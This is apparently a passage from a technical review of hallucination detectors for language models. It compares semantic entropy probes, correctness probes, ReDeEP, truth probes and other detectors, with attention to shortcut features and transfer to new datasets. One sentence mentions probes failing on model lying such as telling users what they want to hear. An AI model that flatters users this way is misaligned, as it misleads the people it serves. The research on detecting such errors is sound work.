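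2. The model answers the same question ten more times, now sampling at random.
3. A second model groups the ten answers by meaning: DeBERTa, a small language model, for short answers and GPT-3.5 for full sentences.
4. They compute the semantic entropy, using each group's share of the ten answers as its probability. It runs from 0, when all ten agree, to 2.30, when all ten differ.
5. A threshold turns the entropy into a label, high or low.
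6. Logistic regression learns to predict that label from the stored hidden state.

The threshold $\gamma$ is the one that makes the two groups of questions as tight as possible around their own means:

$$\gamma^* = \arg\min_\gamma \sum_{H_j < \gamma}(H_j - \bar H_{\text{low}})^2 + \sum_{H_j \ge \gamma}(H_j - \bar H_{\text{high}})^2.$$

If six questions have entropies of 0, 0.33, 0.50, 0.67, 2.03 and 2.16, splitting them into equal halves puts 0.67 in the high group, and the squared distances from each group's mean add up to 1.49. Splitting between 0.67 and 2.03 lowers that sum to 0.25 and labels four questions "low" and two "high". In practice, equal halves did only slightly worse.

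Kossen and colleagues took the hidden state from either the last token of the answer or the last token of the question. Using the question gives a score before the model has written anything. On the dataset it was trained on, the probe predicted high or low entropy with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95 from the end of a short answer, and slightly less well from the end of the question.

### Level at home, ahead on other datasets

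Predicting entropy is only useful if it helps find wrong answers. Kossen and colleagues compared the SEP with a correctness probe. Both were logistic regressions on hidden states, trained on 2,000 examples for short answers and 1,000 for sentence-length answers. The questions came from TriviaQA, SQuAD, NQ Open and the biomedical collection BioASQ. The table gives the SEP's AUROC for detecting wrong answers minus the correctness probe's, in points (hundredths of AUROC), with standard errors.

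| Model and answer length | Same dataset | Other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, short | −0.5 ± 2.6 | 7.7 ± 1.3 |
| Phi-3 Mini, short | 2.1 ± 0.8 | 9.9 ± 2.9 |
| Mistral-7B, short | 2.8 ± 1.4 | 10.5 ± 3.5 |
| Llama-2-70B, short | 1.3 ± 0.7 | 7.9 ± 3.0 |
| Llama-2-70B, sentence | −1.9 ± 7.5 | 2.2 ± 0.4 |
| Llama-3-70B, sentence | −2.0 ± 2.1 | 6.2 ± 1.9 |

The two probes perform about equally well on the dataset they were trained on. On other datasets the SEP does better with every model, though its lead is smaller for sentences than for most of the short answers. Each lead is an average over only four datasets, so its 95% interval extends about 3.2 standard errors either way. The interval runs from about 4 to 12 points for Llama-2-7B and from just below zero to about 22 for Mistral-7B. The SEP leads in all six rows, but the rows share the same four datasets, so they are not independent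 confirmations.

Kossen and colleagues describe the test on other datasets inconsistently. According to the main text, they trained each probe on one dataset and tested it on the rest. According to the captions of their layer-by-layer plots, they trained on every dataset except the test set. The appendix confirms that, for the table above, they trained each probe on a single dataset and scored each test dataset by the mean over the probes trained on the others. This is harder than training on every dataset except the test set. In the ordering by Stacey and colleagues, it is "one dataset, same task", since all four datasets consist of factual questions, so the "new tasks" in Kossen and colleagues' paper are new datasets for the same task.

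The two probes also use different layers. For each type, Kossen and colleagues picked the five adjacent layers with the best AUROC on the home dataset, which for Mistral-7B were layers 28 to 32 for the SEP and 12 to 16 for the correctness probe. The layers that work best on the home dataset may not transfer best, so some of the SEP's lead in the table could come from the choice of layers rather than the labels. The layer-by-layer plots for Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B reduce this concern, because the SEP stayed ahead on other datasets across a range of layers.

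Semantic entropy computed from ten fresh samples ranked answers better than either probe on the other datasets. So did P(True), here with ten graded examples in its prompt, and an entropy over wordings. This directly supports Kuhn and colleagues' expectation that a training-free score would beat a supervised estimator outside its training data. However, semantic entropy requires generating ten extra answers for every question.

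### Why entropy might transfer better

Kossen and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that uncertainty is a property of the model, so the model's hidden states should encode it, whereas a correctness label depends on facts outside the model and on a grader that makes mistakes. As evidence, they show that probes trained to predict entropy reach a clearly higher AUROC in distribution than probes trained to predict correctness. But a target that is easy to predict in distribution may still be hard to predict under distribution shift.

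Grading errors in the correctness labels probably explain some of the SEP's lead over correctness probes, but probably not all of it. For short answers, Kossen and colleagues marked correctness by word overlap with the reference, which can mark a right answer wrong because of its phrasing. In *From Signals to Transfer*, Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) varied the source of the training labels for probes on Qwen-3-8B and got the highest AUROC when a language model did the marking, ahead of word overlap. This suggests that label errors somewhat weakened the correctness probes in the short-answer comparison. Consistent with this, the SEP's lead on Llama-2-70B shrank from 7.9 points to 2.2 when the answers became sentences and GPT-4 marked them. However, the answers were also longer and the training set smaller, and Llama-3-70B still showed a lead of 6.2 points with GPT-4o as the marker.

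The second explanation is that correctness probes learn features of their training dataset, such as which subjects the model does well on. An SEP would instead detect something more general, such as the model's failure to retrieve the relevant facts. Kossen and colleagues leave a direct test of this to future work.

An SEP can also rely on shortcuts. Llama-2-7B's entropy on BioASQ was very easy to predict, even from early layers, and Kossen and colleagues suspect this is because of the question format. BioASQ is the only one of the four datasets with many yes/no questions. With two possible meanings, the entropy can't exceed 0.69, so a probe can predict low entropy just by recognising a yes/no question.

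With Llama-2-7B, the SEP's lead over the correctness probe on transfer was particularly large on BioASQ, where the yes/no format of some questions may also have helped. A guess between yes and no is right about half the time, while Llama-2-7B got only 23.5% of the SQuAD questions right. A probe that has learned to expect low entropy when few answers are possible would therefore rank yes/no answers higher, often correctly. Rerunning the comparison without the yes/no questions would show how much of the lead depends on them.

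To check that SEPs track entropy and not some spurious cue, Kossen and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B TriviaQA questions preceded by a passage containing the answer. They normally leave these passages out because they make the task too easy. With the passages, accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The SEP had never trained on questions with passages, but the probability it assigned to high entropy, which had clustered around 0.9, also fell.

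This is good evidence that the probe responds to more than the topic of the question, since the questions were the same. But adding a passage also makes the prompt longer and changes its form. A control with an irrelevant passage would have shown whether that alone lowers the prediction. Kadavath and colleagues ran a similar check on P(IK), using hints from the wrong problem. The 26% baseline is also odd, because elsewhere in the paper the same model gets 64.8% of TriviaQA right without a passage. The lower figure presumably comes from a different prompt.

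### Answers that are confidently wrong

An SEP relies on the hidden state predicting entropy and on entropy predicting correctness. Even an SEP that predicts entropy perfectly fails where entropy doesn't predict correctness. For example, a model that gives the same wrong answer ten times has an entropy of zero.

Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, show how much the choice of training target can matter even without distribution shift. They trained SEPs and correctness probes on four newer models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using 700 questions per dataset and the hidden state before the answer. A language model graded the answers. The table gives the average AUROC for detecting wrong answers when the probes were trained and tested on the same dataset.

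| Dataset | Semantic entropy, ten samples | SEP | Correctness probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.826 | 0.745 | 0.801 |
| BioASQ | 0.760 | 0.723 | 0.721 |
| MedicalQA | 0.702 | 0.610 | 0.659 |

On average, the SEP matches the correctness probe on BioASQ and trails it by about five points on the other two datasets, a weaker result than Kossen and colleagues reported. Results differ widely between models. For Qwen3 4B on TriviaQA, a substantial share of the questions had an entropy near zero, and the model got some of these right and others wrong. The correctness probe gave these questions a wide range of scores, often rating the wrong answers as riskier, and it scored 0.888 overall, compared with 0.844 for sampled semantic entropy. For Llama 3.2 3B, semantic entropy scored higher, at 0.884 compared with 0.813 for the probe.

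Because the two kinds of probe make partly different mistakes, Phillips and colleagues also combined them. Averaged over the four models, adding the SEP to the correctness probe raised AUROC by 0.023 on TriviaQA, 0.011 on BioASQ and 0.003 on MedicalQA. They did not test how well either probe, or the combination, transfers to another dataset.

Semantic entropy does even worse on questions written to mislead people. On TruthfulQA, which is built around common misconceptions, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.58 for semantic entropy from five samples, compared with 0.77 to 0.92 for probes. An SEP trained to predict entropy on this dataset would therefore have had little information about correctness to learn from.

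### A later comparison that came out the other way

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *ICR Probe*, trained detectors on one dataset and tested them on another, with SEPs as a baseline. The SEP's AUROC fell by 11.67% on average, compared with 10.18% for SAPLMA, a correctness probe. This gap is small compared with how much transfer losses vary between set-ups. In *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026), for example, hidden-state probes lost 0.299 in AUROC. Still, Zhang and colleagues found no sign of the advantage that Kossen and colleagues reported for SEPs.

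The teams disagree partly because they measured different things. A percentage fall, like the Source Drop, compares a probe's score on new data with its own score on data like its training set, while Kossen and colleagues compared two probes on the same new questions. But this difference can't explain the whole disagreement, because the SEPs of Zhang and colleagues already did worse than SAPLMA on data like their training set. Over three models and four datasets, they scored lower in nine of the twelve cases, and their average across all twelve was about 0.08 lower.

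The difficulty there seems to be predicting entropy from the hidden state. With Gemma-2, sampled semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.785 on HaluEval, a set of questions for testing hallucination detectors, while the SEP reached only 0.643. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, the figures were 0.747 and 0.636. In both cases the entropy was informative, but the probe failed to capture it. On TriviaQA, which Kossen and colleagues also used, the two were almost equal, at 0.788 and 0.783.

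Several differences in set-up could have contributed to the different results. Zhang and colleagues describe the SEP as working before the answer, while the main results of Kossen and colleagues come from the end of it. That choice made only a slight difference to how well Kossen and colleagues' probes predicted entropy. Zhang and colleagues also had 8,000 training examples per dataset, four times as many as Kossen and colleagues used for short answers. The extra examples may have helped the correctness probe more if its labels were noisier than the SEP's. No experiment has varied these differences one at a time, so the SEP's lead in the original paper is best treated as a result for linear probes trained with one or two thousand examples on those four datasets.

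An operator may be able to avoid much of the transfer problem by refitting the SEP on a few thousand unlabelled questions from the new domain, since entropy labels require only questions and computing time. Refitting on 2,000 questions takes 20,000 sampled answers, as many as semantic entropy would need for the first 2,000 questions after launch. Kossen and colleagues suggest training on unlabelled text but did not try it. A refitted SEP is a home-trained one, so the results on home datasets suggest that it would match a correctness probe trained on labels from that domain or trail it by up to about eight points.

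## How a detector can score well by recognising the task

Kossen and colleagues suspected that one of their probes predicted low entropy partly by recognising yes/no questions. Such a cue is a *shortcut feature*, meaning that it correlates with the label in the training data for a reason that may not hold elsewhere. In the usual example, an image classifier trained on cows standing on grass and camels standing on sand can tell the animals apart by the ground, and will then mistake a cow on a beach for a camel. If the test set comes from the same source as the training set, the shortcut works there too and raises the score.

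### A rule that never looks at the answer

The best-documented case involves RAGTruth, a dataset of answers that language models wrote from supplied text. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) gave six models 2,965 prompts for three tasks: answering everyday questions from three retrieved passages, summarising news articles, and writing overviews of businesses from listings in JSON, a format of field names and values. Researchers call the third task data-to-text writing. Annotators marked every span that the source contradicts or doesn't support. An answer with any such span counts as a hallucination, even if the unsupported statement is true.

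Llama-2-7B hallucinated in 86% of its data-to-text answers, 52% of its answers to questions and 46% of its summaries. The published evaluation of ReDeEP, a leading hallucination detector, pooled all three tasks. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) noticed this in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, and compared ReDeEP with a rule that flags every data-to-text answer and nothing else. The table gives AUROC on the pooled test set.

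| Detector | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag all data-to-text answers | 0.712 | 0.809 | 0.728 |
| SEP | 0.714 | 0.809 | 0.700 |
| SAPLMA | 0.704 | 0.803 | 0.709 |
| ReDeEP, by token | 0.732 | 0.818 | 0.752 |
| ReDeEP, by chunk of text | 0.746 | 0.824 | 0.729 |

The rule matches or beats both probes and trails ReDeEP by at most 0.034. (Dubanowska and colleagues also report 0.708 for the rule on Llama-3-8B, without explaining the difference.) Training-free scores did no better. *ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) reports 0.51 for perplexity and 0.71 for P(True) on Llama-2-7B.

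The rule's score follows from the hallucination rates alone. Pick a random hallucinated answer and a random clean one. A yes/no rule ranks them correctly if it flags only the hallucinated one, and a tie counts as half. Let TPR be the share of hallucinated answers that the rule flags and FPR the share of clean answers that it flags. Then

$$AUROC = TPR(1-FPR) + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[TPR \cdot FPR + (1-TPR)(1-FPR)\bigr] = 0.5 + \tfrac{1}{2}(TPR - FPR).$$

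With 100 answers per task, the rates above give 184 hallucinated answers and 116 clean ones. The rule correctly flags 86 of the hallucinated answers and wrongly flags 14 of the clean ones, so its TPR is 0.467, its FPR is 0.121 and its AUROC is 0.67, below the reported 0.712.

The gap comes from the test split, which has 150 answers per task and different hallucination rates from the full dataset. Some of the classifiers that Dubanowska and colleagues tried flagged every answer in a task, so their precision equals the hallucination rate there. These rates are 82%, 35% and 34%, which correspond to 123, 52 and 51 hallucinated answers. Flagging only the data-to-text answers therefore gives a TPR of 123/226, an FPR of 27/224 and an AUROC of 0.712, as reported. Data-to-text stands out more in the test split than in the full dataset, so the shortcut raises AUROC more there.

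### ReDeEP one task at a time

Sun and colleagues built ReDeEP on the idea that a model goes wrong when it relies on what it memorised in training instead of the text in front of it. They take two measurements at each token $t$ of the answer. The external context score $E$ uses selected attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information over from earlier tokens. It measures how similar the new token's hidden state is to those of the source tokens that the head attends to most. The parametric knowledge score $P$ uses selected feed-forward layers, which researchers believe store facts, and measures how much each layer changes the model's prediction of the next token. The detector combines the two and averages over the answer:

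$$H_t = \alpha \sum_{l \in F} P_t^{\,l} \;-\; \beta \sum_{(l,h) \in A} E_t^{\,l,h}.$$

ReDeEP contains no trained classifier, but it can still overfit because Sun and colleagues used labelled validation data to choose how many heads and layers to include and how to weight them.

When Dubanowska and colleagues scored the token version separately on each task, most of its apparent skill disappeared.

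| Model | Data-to-text | Question answering | Summaries | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.395 | 0.636 | 0.577 | 0.732 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.668 | 0.650 | 0.534 | 0.818 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.508 | 0.597 | 0.559 | 0.753 |

The pooled score is higher than the score on each of the three tasks because AUROC compares every hallucinated answer with every clean one, and most of those comparisons pair answers from different tasks. The counts in the test split give 50,624 pairs for Llama-2-7B, of which only 13,466 are within a task. ReDeEP averages 0.55 on the within-task pairs, so it must average about 0.80 on the rest to reach 0.732 overall.

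| Pairs of answers (Llama-2-7B) | Share of all pairs | Flag all data-to-text | ReDeEP, by token |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the same task | 27% | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| From different tasks | 73% | 0.79 | 0.80 |

When answers from different tasks are compared, ReDeEP does almost exactly as well as a rule that uses only the task label. This shows that ReDeEP's score tends to be higher on data-to-text answers, but doesn't prove that ReDeEP responds to the JSON. Dubanowska and colleagues did confirm that information about the task is available to a detector, because a logistic regression on Llama-2-7B's last-layer hidden state identified the data-to-text task with an AUROC of 1.0.

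Yeh, Li and Mallick (2025) also score a model's use of its own knowledge in their later detector, *LUMINA*. To validate the score, they check that it is higher on data-to-text writing than on summaries, and it is for all four of their models. This is reasonable evidence that the score measures what they intend, but the same difference between tasks raises a pooled AUROC on RAGTruth, whether or not the score can tell a good overview from a bad one. Their main result on RAGTruth, 0.765 on Llama-2-7B, is a pooled AUROC.

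Recognising the task is useful to an operator whose requests come in the same mix as RAGTruth, because data-to-text answers are usually wrong, but a one-line rule is enough for that. For someone who only produces summaries, the relevant figure is 0.58. Niu and colleagues reported results by task from the start. *Leveraging Low-Level Symbolic Competences for Unsupervised Grounding in Hallucination Detection* (2026) also does this, and adds a macro-average that weights each task equally. ReDeEP's macro-average on Llama-2-7B would be 0.54.

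RAGTruth contains some signal beyond the task. Logistic regression on Llama-2-7B's hidden states reached 0.690 on question answering, 0.656 on data-to-text and 0.638 on summaries, compared with 0.795 overall.

### From RAGTruth to other datasets

Dubanowska and colleagues then applied the detectors to SQuAD, where the model answers questions about Wikipedia passages. The table shows results for Llama-2-7B and includes a classifier that uses the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a hidden state as a long list of mostly inactive features.

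| Method | Fitted on SQuAD, tested on SQuAD | Fitted on RAGTruth, tested on SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.686 | 0.514 |
| Random forest | 0.658 | 0.503 |
| Sparse autoencoder classifier | 0.668 | 0.485 |
| ReDeEP | 0.516 | 0.516 |
| SAPLMA | not reported | 0.552 |

Logistic regression, the forest and the autoencoder classifier have Target Drops between 0.15 and 0.19 and fall to chance. ReDeEP has no drop because it was already near chance with settings tuned on SQuAD, so poor transfer does not explain its failure.

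Shortcuts may not explain all of the drop. The labelling method changed along with the questions. Human annotators marked unsupported spans in RAGTruth, while on SQuAD a language model compared each answer with a reference. The reported AUROCs for the three classifiers that dropped also appear to come from yes/no outputs and not from the underlying scores, so the formula for the data-to-text rule applies to them as well. A classifier that flags everything has a TPR and an FPR of 1, which gives an AUROC of exactly 0.5 however well its scores rank the answers. A change in the base rate could therefore look like a complete loss of ranking. SAPLMA's AUROC seems to come from the underlying scores, but at 0.552 it is still close to chance.

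Transfer between RAGTruth's own tasks was about as poor. Logistic regression trained on one task and tested on another scored between 0.45 and 0.56, but with the same settings it scored only 0.56 to 0.60 on the task it was trained on, so there was little room for a drop. Recognising data-to-text prompts can't explain these scores, since each training set contained a single task. A probe could still use other cues, such as length, since Niu and colleagues found more hallucinations in longer answers. Changing task also didn't always lower the score. SAPLMA scored 0.653 on data-to-text after training on summaries and 0.533 after training on data-to-text itself.

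Using settings tuned on a different dataset was enough to lower ReDeEP's score. Dubanowska and colleagues tested it with Llama-3-8B on Dolly, a smaller collection of summaries, questions and information extraction from accurate source texts. It scored 0.622 with settings tuned on Dolly and 0.5005 with settings tuned on RAGTruth. Sun and colleagues had chosen very different settings for this model, with one head and one layer for Dolly and three heads and thirty layers for RAGTruth. On RAGTruth, switching to the Dolly settings lowered the score only slightly, from 0.754 to 0.723, which is still about what the data-to-text rule gets.

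### Negated sentences

An older experiment found a different shortcut by making a much simpler change to the data. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) trained SAPLMA-style probes on the hidden states of LLaMA 30B as it processed true and false statements about topics such as animals, cities and companies. The statements were ready-made rather than the model's own answers, but the probe's job is much the same. They tested the probes on one held-out topic at a time, then on negated versions of the statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table gives accuracy, with the range over three layers. About half of the statements in each set are true, so guessing scores about 0.5.

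| Test set | Original | Negated | Negated, after training on the originals and on negations from the other topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 0.81–0.83 | 0.37–0.41 | 0.53–0.60 |
| Companies | 0.72–0.77 | 0.43–0.56 | 0.57–0.63 |

The probes did worse than chance on negated facts. A probe that ignored the word "not" would score about 0.18, because it would be wrong wherever it had been right on the original statements. The probes scored between 0.18 and chance, so "not" evidently affected their output, but far too little. Adding several hundred negated statements about companies to the training set raised their score on negated facts only slightly above chance.

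Levinstein and Herrmann think the probes found a property that coincides with truth in the training set. Their candidates are being true and free of negation, being true and written like Wikipedia, and being commonly believed. They also argue that more labels can't fully solve this problem. People can only label statements whose truth is settled, and those statements also tend to be widely believed and easy to look up, so no labelled set can separate truth from all the properties that coincide with it.

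Levinstein and Herrmann also tested *contrast-consistent search*, which trains a probe without correctness labels on pairs consisting of a statement and its negation. The training objective only requires the two probabilities to add up to about 1 and the probe to be confident. In one layer, the probe gave affirmative statements an average probability of 0.99 and negated ones 0.01. It met both requirements almost perfectly by detecting negation, but its accuracy was 57%. A method that fits weights can therefore learn a shortcut even without correctness labels.

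Later work found that the failure depends on the model. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on negations. The probes failed on all six topics for Llama-2-7B, but transferred on four for Llama-3.1-8B and all six for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. *Truth is Universal* reports 94% accuracy on simple true and false statements with a classifier designed to handle negation.

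### How much of the transfer token probabilities explain

Those experiments do not include a comparison with a training-free score on the new data. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) made this comparison in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, using ten datasets that included trivia, arithmetic, film reviews and common-sense puzzles. They improved the probe by reading the hidden state at the tokens that contain the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a long sentence about the capital of Connecticut. Their best training-free baseline was the lowest logit (the raw score that the model turns into a probability) among the same tokens.

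The probe clearly outperformed the baseline when tested on the same dataset it was trained on. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, it reached an AUROC of 0.85 on TriviaQA, against 0.75 for the baseline. The figures were 0.92 and 0.71 on mathematics, and 0.92 and 0.53 on Winobias, a test of how models resolve pronouns.

Orgad and colleagues then trained a probe on each dataset and tested it on the other nine. The probe rarely beat the baseline on the same test set, although most of its scores were above 0.5, which alone would suggest partial transfer. The exceptions were mostly pairs of datasets that require similar skills. Probes transferred fairly well among TriviaQA, HotpotQA and a set of questions about film roles, which all involve recalling facts, and among three datasets that test common-sense reasoning.

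The test favoured the probes, which makes the result stronger. Orgad and colleagues chose the layer and token that worked best on the test dataset, which an operator without labels for that dataset couldn't do. They also recorded the larger of AUROC and 1 − AUROC, so a probe that ranked answers backwards with an AUROC of 0.30 was recorded as 0.70. No score could fall below 0.5 under this rule, so a score above 0.5 means little.

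They conclude that the information that transfers was probably already in the logits. The results are consistent with this but don't quite establish it, because two scores can have the same AUROC and make different mistakes. Combining the probe with the logits on a new dataset would show whether the probe still adds anything. For an operator choosing between them, the result still favours the logits on skills the probe wasn't trained on, because they do about as well as the probe and need no training.

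### Is there a general signal to find?

Orgad and colleagues take the failures to mean that models represent truth in several separate, skill-specific ways. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) goes further and calls these representations irreconcilable. Its evidence is that probes trained on different tasks have very different weights and share few features, and that a mixture of probes didn't generalise reliably either.

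If probes trained on different datasets learn different weights, that is only weak evidence that the model lacks a general signal of correctness. A hidden state has thousands of dimensions, and on any one dataset many sets of weights may separate right answers from wrong ones about equally well. If a general feature and a shortcut both predict the label in the training set, the probe may rely on the shortcut because it is stronger. The same reasoning applies when a probe fails to transfer. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) found that a probe trained only on TruthfulQA was close to chance on other datasets. This shows that the probe could fit TruthfulQA without a general signal, but the model may still have one.

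*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) offers more direct evidence. Its linear probes transferred well between most kinds of truth, including factual, logical and ethical statements, but failed on some kinds of lying, such as telling users what they want to hear. A single probe trained on all the domains did well on all of them. That result alone could mean that the probe had combined several narrow features, since it has enough weights to do so. But removing directions from the hidden states one group at a time revealed some that served every domain, some that served a few and some that served only one.

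The more defensible reading is that at least some models have a general signal, and that training a probe on a narrow dataset does not favour that signal over other cues. How widely the signal applies is less certain. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) made the task harder within a fixed domain and found truth probes more fragile than earlier work had assumed. The obvious remedy for a probe that learned the wrong cue is training data built to remove shortcuts.

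That remedy may not fix shortcuts that the answering model itself has learned. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) trained language models on synthetic data containing a misleading correlation and varied its strength. When the correlation was strong, most detectors, including perplexity, entropy and a linear probe, lost much of their precision. The same happened with a pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter model that learned the synthetic facts after pretraining.

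## Detectors reported to hold up in new domains

In 2025, four teams reported detectors that kept much of their accuracy in new domains. Three teams replaced the raw hidden state with attention weights, distances from a set of correct answers, or the changes that each layer makes. The fourth kept the hidden state and collected more detailed labels. The tests varied widely in how much their data differed from the training data and in which training-free scores they included.

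### New topics and languages

Shelmanov, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025), in *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question*, train an *uncertainty head*, a small add-on network that scores individual claims within a long answer. For each token, the network takes in the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens at that point and the attention weights on the two preceding tokens, which set how much those tokens contribute to the computation at the current one. The attention weights come from many attention heads and layers. A transformer of one or two layers combines both kinds of input across the answer, and a classifier uses the average over a claim's tokens to estimate the probability that the claim is false. The language model stays frozen, and the uncertainty head adds about 5% to the computing time.

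For training data, Mistral 7B wrote 3,300 biographies of fairly famous people. GPT-4o split them into 57,671 claims and marked each as supported, unsupported or unknown, which cost about $100. For the test sets, Mistral 7B answered 100 prompts on each of seven other topics, and GPT-4o split and labeled the answers in the same way.

Detectors are scored by PR-AUC, the area under the curve of precision (the share of flagged claims that are unsupported) against recall (the share of unsupported claims that the detector flags). Random guessing gets a PR-AUC equal to the fraction of claims that are unsupported. This fraction varies by topic, so PR-AUC values from different topics are not directly comparable. The table includes SAPLMA, the hidden-state probe, for comparison.

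| Topic | Guessing | Best training-free score | SAPLMA | Uncertainty head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies (training topic) | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Cities | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| Films | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| Inventions | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| Books | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| Artworks | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Landmarks | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
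| Historical events | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.37 |

Claim-conditioned probability, which combines token probabilities with a small model that judges entailment, was always the best training-free score or tied for best. The uncertainty head beat it by 0.16 on biographies and by an average of 0.17 on the new topics, so the head's advantage did not shrink when the topic changed.

However, SAPLMA, an ordinary hidden-state probe, also beat the best training-free score on five of the seven new topics, so the shift was probably mild. Every prompt asks the model to describe something famous, and the answers, like biographies, are full of names, dates and places. Adding training data from the other topics raised the head's scores by at most 0.02, which also suggests that the topics are alike. All four training-free baselines use token probabilities from a single answer, so the comparison leaves out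 semantic entropy and other sampling methods.

Shelmanov and colleagues argue that detectors using hidden states generalise poorly because hidden states encode so much about the domain. A detector using attention weights and token probabilities scored 0.642, and adding hidden states to the same architecture lowered the score to 0.589. However, they ran this comparison on held-out biographies, so it shows overfitting within a domain and provides little evidence about transfer.

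The results in other languages are better evidence. The answering model was Gemma 2 9B, and the detectors were trained only on English biographies. On Chinese biographies, the hidden-state probe SAPLMA scored 0.33, below the 0.44 of average token entropy, which needs no training. Two attention-based detectors beat token entropy: the uncertainty head scored 0.54, and Lookback Lens, a logistic regression on how much attention goes to the prompt instead of the generated text, scored 0.48. The head's lead over the best training-free score was 0.15 in English, 0.13 in German, 0.10 in Chinese and 0.09 in Russian.

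### Other collections of questions

The detector that Zhang and colleagues propose, ICR Probe, measures how each layer updates the hidden state. A layer adds two things to it, an attention output and a feed-forward output. Comparing the sizes of the two would be misleading, because the feed-forward part takes the attention output as an input and may only reinforce it. Zhang and colleagues instead compute a score for each token and layer in three steps:

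1. They average the attention weights over the layer's attention heads, which gives a distribution over the tokens in the context.
2. They project the update onto the hidden states of those same tokens and turn the resulting lengths into a second distribution.
3. They compare the two distributions on the 20 tokens that receive the most attention, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions match and grows as they differ.

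$$ICR_i^{\,\ell} = JSD\bigl(\text{Proj}_i^{\,\ell},\ \text{Attn}_i^{\,\ell}\bigr).$$

A low score means that the update points towards the tokens that attention selected, so attention probably drove it. A high score suggests that the feed-forward part also contributed. Averaging the scores over tokens gives one number per layer, and a network with about 16,000 parameters learns to predict correctness from these numbers.

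Zhang and colleagues expect this to transfer because the average score at each layer follows nearly the same curve on all four of their datasets. That is evidence against a large covariate shift, but it doesn't rule out concept shift, since the same pattern of scores could still imply a different chance of error on each dataset.

They trained the probe on one dataset at a time and tested it on the other three. With Gemma-2, its AUROC fell by 8.61% on average, compared with 10.18% for SAPLMA and 11.67% for the SEP. They didn't compare the transferred probe with training-free scores, but their results for two other models allow that comparison. The fourth column below is the average over the three probes trained on other datasets.

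| Model | Test set | Trained on the same dataset | Trained on another dataset | Semantic entropy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | HaluEval | 0.800 | 0.759 | 0.759 | 0.544 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | SQuAD | 0.746 | 0.694 | 0.690 | 0.530 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA | 0.792 | 0.741 | 0.735 | 0.613 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | TriviaQA | 0.768 | 0.664 | 0.758 | 0.697 |
| Llama-3-8B | HaluEval | 0.760 | 0.736 | 0.746 | 0.592 |
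| Llama-3-8B | SQuAD | 0.763 | 0.690 | 0.733 | 0.640 |
| Llama-3-8B | HotpotQA | 0.798 | 0.720 | 0.734 | 0.672 |
| Llama-3-8B | TriviaQA | 0.733 | 0.596 | 0.721 | 0.701 |

ICR Probe beats semantic entropy in all eight rows when it is trained and tested on the same dataset. When it is tested on a different dataset, it is about level with semantic entropy in three rows and behind in five. For an operator who can't generate the extra samples that semantic entropy needs, perplexity is the more relevant comparison. The transferred probe beats perplexity on every dataset except TriviaQA, where it loses with both models. Its lowest result was 0.566, for a Llama-3 probe trained on SQuAD and tested on TriviaQA.

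The average loss also includes an easy pair of datasets, HotpotQA and HaluEval, since HaluEval's question-answering part draws on HotpotQA. The Llama-3 probe trained on HotpotQA scored 0.778 on HaluEval, higher than the one trained on HaluEval.

### From free text to multiple choice

A different approach is to ask how unusual an answer's hidden states are compared with those of correct answers. The Mahalanobis distance of a hidden state $h$ from the centre $\mu$ of a cloud of training states takes into account how widely the cloud spreads in each direction:

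$$d(h) = (h-\mu)^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h-\mu).$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which describes the spread of the training states. Suppose hidden states had only two dimensions, and the training states had a standard deviation of 2 in the first and 0.5 in the second. A new state two units from the centre would score $(2/2)^2 = 1$ if it lay along the first dimension and $(2/0.5)^2 = 16$ if it lay along the second, where such a deviation is much rarer.

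Earlier versions for text generation averaged an answer's hidden states before measuring the distance, and ranked answers little better than chance. Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*, measure it for each token and then average. They also build the cloud only from answers that pass a quality check, which on two datasets raised the PRR by 0.2 to 0.3. Their method therefore uses correctness labels twice, first to select the cloud and then to train a regression:

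1. Split the labelled answers in two, and use the first part to fit a centre and a covariance matrix for every layer.
2. For each answer in the second part, compute its average token distance at every layer.
3. Compress these distances to ten numbers and fit a linear regression that predicts the answer's quality.

The version they tested on new domains uses a relative distance, which subtracts the distance to a second cloud, fitted on background text, so that a token that is unusual in any text counts for less.

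They combine the result with MSP in two ways. One adds the sequence probability to the regression as another input. The other is a hybrid, which Stacey and colleagues describe as using MSP alone for answers that resemble the training data and mixing in the density score for the rest.

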